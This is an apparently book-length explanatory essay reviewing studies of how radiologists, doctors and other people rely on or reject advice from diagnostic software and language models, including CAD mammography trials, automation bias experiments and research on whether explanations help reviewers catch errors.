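In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published data on about 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities used computer-aided detection (CAD). Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that with CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate did not change. At that lower specificity, radiologists recalled about 128 of every 1,000 women without cancer, instead of 98.

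In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of nearly 324,000 women and 271 radiologists, covering 2003 to 2009. By then the extra false alarms had gone. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had significantly lower sensitivity when they used it.

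Neither study assigned CAD at random. Facilities that bought it may have differed from those that did not, and a radiologist who used it at one workplace but not another may have seen different patients at each. Still, CAD was meant to raise sensitivity, and neither study found that it did.

A British trial gave a more favourable result. Screening programmes in Britain, as in many European countries, have two people read each mammogram, which finds 4% to 14% more cancers than one person reading alone. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two without it. Of the 31,057 women in the trial, 28,723 had their mammograms read both ways so that the researchers could compare the methods on the same women.

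One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled slightly more women. AuntMinnie (2008) reports that the two methods together found 8.0 cancers per 1,000, so they found partly different cancers, and each missed about one in eight of those that at least one of them found.

This contradicts the American studies less directly than it may seem to. The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the software. It does show that a programme could replace its second reader with CAD and find about as many cancers. That could be useful to a health service short of radiologists, even if CAD also made the remaining reader a little less careful.

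### Screening trials with deep learning

Newer systems use deep learning, in which software learns to recognise cancers from large numbers of past mammograms. The most important trial of such a system is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader.

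The trial mainly tested whether this would let more cancers through. Missed cancers can't be counted on the day of screening, so the researchers waited for *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that threshold. They could not show that AI support reduced interval cancers, and told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show this.

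Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, appeared later. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have appeared as interval cancers within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

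Results from routine use are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, at nearly the same recall rate. After Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither was a randomised trial, but chance is unlikely to explain why their results agree.

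The gains may again be larger for less specialised readers. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists in which AI raised the general radiologists' detection rate to about that of the specialists.

### Are readers less vigilant in the trials?

MASAI's results are good news for women, but they don't show whether radiologists became worse at finding cancers that the AI had missed. The trial measured how well radiologists and the AI performed together, so gains from the AI could have outweighed any losses from less careful reading.

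A trial's overall sensitivity does not show how often readers find the cancers that the AI missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI leaves 15% of cancers unmarked. If readers overlook 60% of those and dismiss 12.4% of the marked ones, they miss 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.124 = 19.5% of all cancers, the same as in the AI group of MASAI. If they overlook 90% of the unmarked cancers but dismiss only 7.1% of the marked ones, they also miss 19.5%, although they find only 10% of the unmarked cancers instead of 40%.

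In MASAI, the AI group had marks, risk scores and fewer second readers, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A second reader might have caught cancers that the first missed because the AI had not marked them, or might have missed them for the same reason.

Sorting mammograms by risk could itself affect vigilance, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments established that effect, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if about 0.4% of women screened have cancer and software removes the safest half of the mammograms, the rate among the rest only doubles to 0.8%. Cancer is even rarer than average among the mammograms that the AI rates as low-risk, so a radiologist who reads them alone is looking for something extremely rare in images that a usually reliable machine has already rated as safe. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback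 reduce the low prevalence effect* cites laboratory work in which accurate CAD marks reduced the misses caused by rarity but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers.

There is some evidence that readers can remain sceptical of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion from either a person or an AI. The odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. However, the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its wrong opinions must have been false alarms. The result may therefore show only that readers are good at rejecting an AI's false alarms, as Taib's readers were, not that they find the cancers it misses.

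Researchers could measure vigilance more directly by collecting all the cancers that the AI left unmarked in a screening trial, both those the radiologists found anyway and those that appeared later as interval cancers. They could then mix the original mammograms, a few at a time, into the ordinary work of readers who do not use the AI. If those readers recalled a clearly larger share of the women than the trial's radiologists had, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the absence of marks had reduced detection.

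## Rejecting wrong advice: prescriptions, diagnoses and language models

In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice from software on cases they would have got right by themselves, though the reported rate depends partly on how researchers count. This happens even though wrong advice should be easier to reject than a missed finding is to notice. A doctor can see the recommended drug or diagnosis and compare it with her own opinion, whereas a mammogram reader has nothing on the screen to question when the software fails to mark a cancer.

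### Five figures for the same behaviour

Some researchers ask a doctor for her answer, show her the machine's advice and then ask again. They count how often she changes a right answer to the wrong one the machine suggested. The medical literature calls this a *negative consultation*, and we can call it a harmful switch. Other researchers show the advice from the start. They compare doctors' accuracy on the cases where the advice is wrong to that of a control group that judges the same cases unaided.

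In an invented example, a doctor makes 1,000 decisions and the software advises her wrongly on 200 of them. Working alone, she would get 140 of those 200 right. The wrong advice makes her change 42 of the 140, leaving 98 right, or 49% of the 200. When the advice is right, she is right 90% of the time.

| What the researchers report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches as a share of all decisions | 42 ÷ 1,000 | 4.2% |
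| Harmful switches as a share of right first answers that met wrong advice | 42 ÷ 140 | 30% |
| Accuracy alone, minus accuracy with wrong advice | 70% − 49% | 21 points |
| Accuracy with right advice, minus accuracy with wrong advice | 90% − 49% | 41 points |
| Wrong answers as a share of wrong-advice cases | 102 ÷ 200 | 51% |

The 4.2% measures how much harm a hospital should expect from software that errs this often. It would halve if the software made half as many mistakes, even if the doctor were no more careful. The 21 points measure how much a piece of wrong advice lowers her accuracy. The 41 points and the 51% both overstate that effect. The 41 points include the help she gets from right advice, and the 51% includes 60 wrong answers, out of 102, that she would have given anyway.

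The design of an experiment can also change what people do. A doctor who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. One who sees the advice first may never form her own opinion, so she has no first answer to switch from. People who answer the same question twice also change their minds for no particular reason, as the British mammogram readers did in about 28% of their decisions. A count of harmful switches will include some of these changes unless a control group answers twice without advice.

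### Electrocardiograms and prescriptions

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart, and many ECG machines print a computer's interpretation next to the trace. In 2003 Tsai and colleagues published an experiment in which 30 doctors training in internal medicine read ECGs with and without this interpretation. When the computer was right, seeing its interpretation raised the share of findings the doctors read correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, though this drop could have been due to chance.

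In the same experiment, doctors agreed with the computer's mistakes 68% of the time when they could see its interpretation, and made the same mistakes 35% of the time when they could not. About half of the 68% therefore came from traces that doctors misread in the same way without the computer's help. Without that control, we might blame the computer for all of it.

Doctors in ordinary practice seem to do better. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that the computer wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Unlike Tsai's doctors, they could examine the patient. A quarter is still a high rate, because a trained person can often see this mistake on the trace.

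In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26% in relative terms. If doctors working alone get 40% of such cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%. That is a rise of about 10 percentage points, so the two results may well describe similar behaviour.

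Prescribers, like spellers, can often look up the right answer. In 2017 David Lyell and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients and could look up any drug in a reference. The prescribing software sometimes gave correct alerts, sometimes incorrect ones and sometimes none. Correct alerts helped the students avoid errors. With incorrect alerts they made more errors than with no alerts, both because they let through dangerous prescriptions that the software had not flagged and because they followed false warnings.

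In a later analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that the students looked things up less when they had the alerts, and that those who made errors had checked less. Making verification easy therefore does not ensure that people do it. Students in an experiment may also take alerts more seriously than working doctors, who see so many that they dismiss most of them.

### Does experience protect?

The largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

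| Readers | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test using only correct suggestions would hardly have distinguished the experts from the others. The experts were more accurate than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got fewer than half of those ratings right.

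Every reader saw a suggestion every time, so these falls of 37 to 60 points compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. They therefore overstate the harm, but the size of the overstatement is unknown without ratings of the same 12 mammograms by the same readers without advice. The error rate of 30% was also far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. Readers may still be no better at resisting wrong advice in practice, since people tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

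The ten correct ratings at the start may have mattered less than the researchers intended. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites an experiment on suggested diagnoses in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

A smaller experiment gives more reason to think that experience helps people reject wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiologists in training 15 invented cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". For each case, half the trainees saw a sensible estimate and half saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases with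 a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

Dusunceli Atman's senior trainees resisted wrong advice almost completely, but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not. The right answer was easier to recognise in the trainees' task. The trainees read written reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what the words implied could work out the answer, and the wrong estimates were far from it. Dratsch's readers had to judge an image, where a neighbouring rating can look nearly as plausible as the correct one. The senior trainees seem to have recognised the wrong estimates, since their median confidence in them was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the junior trainees.

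### Moving halfway towards a wrong number

Advice can also mislead people who do not accept it outright. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. With fewer, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The participants repeated the task two weeks later with a working AI system's estimates on the screen.

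In the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own earlier number had a weight of 0.55, close to the equal weighting that Pálfi and colleagues found among general practitioners. Such averaging can turn a right answer into a wrong one without anybody deciding to trust the machine. If a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI estimates 40%, averaging the two gives 30%, and a sample that she would have rejected now passes.

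The AI's advice moved estimates from the right side of the 25% line, which matters for sequencing, to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the right side in 29. The average error still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, because most estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the line. A laboratory that looked only at average error would conclude that the AI had helped, and might not notice that it was sending more unsuitable samples for sequencing.

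The 7% figure could be too low or too high. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But someone whose first estimate was 24% could easily write 26% two weeks later without any help, and the experiment had no group who made both estimates alone to measure this variation.

Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, because that comparison uses nearly all of the assessments.

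### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model can produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis and a right one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who know this are still misled. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names the model as ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

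The physicians given faulty advice averaged about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for those given sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, the gap on those cases was about twice as large as the average gap. Part of the gap may exist because sound advice helped the control group. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to faulty advice. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant was trained and untrained doctors might have done worse.

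Physicians also use language models to draft messages, where an error is one sentence among many. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors writing their own replies would probably not make the same errors, so a control group matters less here than in studies of diagnosis.

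Clinicians who have tried such drafts with real patients seem less willing to send them unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots they seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. But a clinician may shorten a draft or soften its tone without checking its facts, so frequent editing does not prove that errors get caught.

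### When doctor and machine make the same mistake

Tsai's experiment showed that doctors often make the same errors as a computer even when they haven't seen its advice, and a recent study found the same with a language model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In 140 consultations, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor did not see.

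When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The matches can't all be attributed to over-reliance, because the cases were difficult and the assistant and the doctors often chose the same obvious wrong answer. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to 37, so the study is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

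The doctors did better overall with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without. This scoring favours the assistant, because doctors can add its suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnoses. When only the first diagnosis counted, the figures were 56% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The unaided doctors were also not allowed to look anything up, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

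The measured benefit was greatest on the hardest cases, at 44 percentage points, while on the easiest cases the doctors did slightly better alone. The researchers classed a case as hard if the unaided doctors in this study got it wrong, so some cases would have been classed as hard by chance. The aided doctors would have done better on those cases even with a useless assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result only as an idea for further research.

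In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors copy a chatbot's suggestions. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes with patients who had not used it.

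If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes on the chatbot's patients should have differed from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell the two kinds of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot.

It is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the general character of the notes, but weaker evidence about what happens when its advice is wrong. The diagnoses in the reports and notes agreed in 67% of cases. Outright disagreement occurred in only 3% to 6% of cases in the areas compared, and in the rest the doctor had written nothing to compare. If the chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have written anyway, copying is almost impossible to detect from the notes. The analysis also did not identify the wrong reports and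 track what the specialists did with them, which would be the most useful evidence for judging the check.

### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, although a doctor who ignores good advice can harm a patient as much as one who follows bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

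One experiment compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials.

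Those percentages are less alarming than they appear. Each cadet did five easy trials, and about 44% of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easy trials with advice. The published percentages are based on 516. They therefore seem to include trials where the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

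We can make a rough correction by assuming that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in their practice round. They would then have rejected about 30 of the 59 right suggestions that contradicted them (half) and followed about 20 of 199 wrong ones (10%). This correction doesn't change the main finding that, when the advice contradicted them, these cadets were more likely to keep a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

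The gap between cadets and the public is harder to interpret. In the practice round, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. After adjusting for practice scores, Kahn and colleagues still found that cadets followed wrong advice less often, and they tentatively attribute this to military education. But the cadets also differed from the public in many other ways and took the test three years later.

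The best-known example of under-reliance in medicine is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half with their usual reference sources and half with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

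A physician who had copied GPT-4's answers would apparently have scored higher than most of her colleagues. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors asked the model poor questions and that others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. A more general reason may be that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A doctor whose reasoning has already led her to a different answer will probably arrive at that answer again when she checks.

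### When the pair does worse than the machine

Goh's result fits a wider pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

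The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between answers, as in most of the medical tasks described here. Results were more favourable in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but there were far fewer of these experiments. The studies date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved the language models that doctors now use. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also cites a 2025 review by Tobias Rieger and colleagues, whose conclusion about highly reliable systems is similar. It gives examples from baggage screening and face matching as well as medicine.

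The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 260 cases, with the AI right in 180 and the doctor in 80. The accuracy of her final decisions depends on how she settles these disagreements.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | AI errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right answers in total |
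|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always keeps her own | 80 | 180 | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| Overrules mainly when she has good reason | 50 | 30 | 920 |

If a doctor tosses a coin whenever she and a more accurate AI disagree, she will do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. The meta-analysis found the same pattern on average. To do better than the AI in a yes-or-no task, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. This is hard when the AI is right in most disagreements, and it gets harder as the AI improves because there are fewer errors for her to correct.

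People are often sure when they are wrong, so feeling sure is not enough reason to reject advice. In-Mind suggests several reasons why people overrule accurate systems too often. They underestimate how accurate the systems are, even after seeing the figures. They feel they ought to contribute something, especially if they are responsible for the result. They may also trust advice less when it comes from a machine, although the evidence on this is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

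The comparison with the better of the two has its own limits. A hospital may not know whether its doctors or its software will do better on next year's patients. Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal, although a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

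## Giving the reviewer reasons: what explanations do

A doctor working with a machine that is more accurate than she is needs a way to tell which of its suggestions to overrule. Many researchers hoped that explanations would let her see the reasons for each suggestion and reject those with bad reasons. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and its explanation highlights a flaw in the image outside the lung, she has grounds to distrust the diagnosis even if she knows nothing else about the program. Lim and colleagues' case for explanations depends on doctors being able to use explanations this way in practice.

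### What each kind of explanation lets a person check

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. On a chest X-ray, it might colour a patch of the left lung. The doctor can check whether the software used a sensible part of the image, but not how it interpreted that part. The map may look the same whether the software correctly identified pneumonia or misclassified an old scar as pneumonia.

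A *list of weighted factors* shows how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score. For the patient with a 12% risk of returning to hospital, the list might start from an average risk of 7%, add four points for past admissions, two for age and one for his many medicines, and subtract two for healthy kidneys. The doctor can check that these facts are right and notice that the list leaves out his wife's death, but she can't tell whether past admissions should add four points or two.

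A *written rationale* is an argument for the answer in ordinary language, sometimes with links to sources. The doctor can follow the argument, compare its statements with what she knows and open any linked sources.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes how the software produced its output. A list of factors is faithful when the software calculates its score by adding up points for those factors. For more complex models, many heat maps and factor lists come from a separate calculation that only approximates what the model did. A language model's rationale may not describe the process at all. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that it usually offers evidence for the answer, and the model may have reached that answer another way. A cited source doesn't describe the process either, but it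 may show whether the answer is true.

### Explanations that persuade

In early experiments, people made better decisions when software explained its suggestions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the software in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the software 87%, and the two together 75%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people accept more suggestions will improve their results, including an explanation they don't read.

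Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions. The software got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the software's suggestion and confidence level, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. One of the researchers wrote these arguments, making a logical-sounding case for wrong answers as well as right ones.

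On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when shown the software's suggestion and its confidence, which was also better than the software did alone. When the words behind the suggestion were highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the suggested answer led people to accept more suggestions whether the software was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the software's errors with an explanation than without one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors for themselves and then learned to rely on the software less.

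The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the software was unsure. People then agreed with fewer of the suggestions it was unsure about, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt a suggestion still need to be able to work out whether it is wrong.

Clinicians might do better, since they know what a good reason looks like in their own field. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician was meant to see three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also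 saw image explanations of the predictions.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased models highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations are supposed to expose such bad reasons, yet these reduced the harm by only about two points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the favourable end of that interval, clinicians with the biased model would still have done about four points worse than on their own. The explanations may have helped so little because a highlighted bone doesn't show that the model was using bone density as a sign of age.

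Smaller studies give similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a prediction, then with both a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the heat map always came last, that increase could have come from looking at the scan again.

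Lists of factors have done no better. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants diagnosed strep throat with advice from a model. They found 60% to 62% of the infections whether the advice came with a list of factors, examples, or figures on the model's performance. The comparison didn't include a group that received advice alone, so it can't show whether any of the three helped.

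### Telling people how accurate the tool is

"Transparency" can also mean telling people how often a tool is right, without explaining any particular suggestion. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this on more than 600 people without medical training. Each person looked for cancer in 200 mammograms, and the researchers had added a cancer to 12 of them. Depending on the group, a simulated CAD tool marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. The researchers told half of these groups the figure and left the others to find out for themselves. Another group had no tool.

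Knowing the tool's accuracy did not change how many cancers people missed. When the accuracy was 33% or 67%, people who knew it raised more false alarms than people who used the same tool without knowing. At 83%, knowing the accuracy made no difference to false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that transparency led people to trust the tool too much. People may also have misunderstood the figure. In the 67% version, the tool correctly marked eight of the 12 cancers, but it also put marks in the wrong place on 49 images, 47 of which showed no cancer. Only eight of the 57 marked images, or 14%, therefore had a mark on a cancer. Someone told that the tool marks 67% of cancers could easily think that a marked spot has a 67% chance of being cancer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same mistake should have caused extra false alarms in the 83% version, where only 10 of 58 marked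 images had a correct mark.

The result is also less alarming than the paper's title suggests. People who knew the figure did not raise significantly more false alarms than people with no tool. Knowing the figure seems to have reduced the tool's benefit without leaving people worse off than having no tool.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people reasonably ignore explanations that save them no work. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. If an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, people should use it and catch more errors.

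They tested this idea with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side.

The drawn route measurably reduced over-reliance in the large mazes but not in the small and medium ones. Following the line is much quicker than searching for the exit in a large maze, but only slightly easier in a small one.

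The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line but were hard to use. In the large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

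In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, or about 45 in total, so the true error rate could still be around 6%. Designers could seldom use this method, because software that can detect an illegal step in its own route could avoid suggesting that route.

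Explanations also make errors easier to spot in mazes than in medicine. Every wrong suggestion in these studies came with a visibly wrong route, whereas real software can give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis.

### Does the explanation let her verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalized this finding, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. On this view, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the software reached that answer. A person can check a route through the maze by following it, without knowing how the software found it. A faithful explanation may be useless for checking the answer, for instance if it consists of thousands of numerical weights.

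Even very poor software can improve the accuracy of someone who can verify its suggestions. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and her software is right only 10% of the time, but she can always recognise a correct suggestion. She accepts those and does the other tasks herself, so she is right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases. The gain of two percentage points may not justify the time she spends checking the software's mistakes.

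To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and recorded whether people given explained suggestions did better than both people alone and the software alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the suggestions in five of the tasks, and people did better in all five. People did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did better when they saw only the suggestion and its confidence.

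The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The two groups also differ in their tasks. The first includes mazes and trivia questions, which have definite answers, while the second includes predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, which no explanation could settle. The table therefore supports the claim that explanations help when tasks are verifiable, but it is weaker evidence that a better explanation would help with tasks that are not.

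Three common explanations show how the argument works in practice.

A quoted source lets a reviewer check an answer easily when a single sentence can settle the question. If software answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence saying so from an encyclopaedia the reviewer trusts, she can verify the answer by reading that sentence. A quotation from a judgment can show a lawyer what the court said, but not whether a higher court later overruled it.

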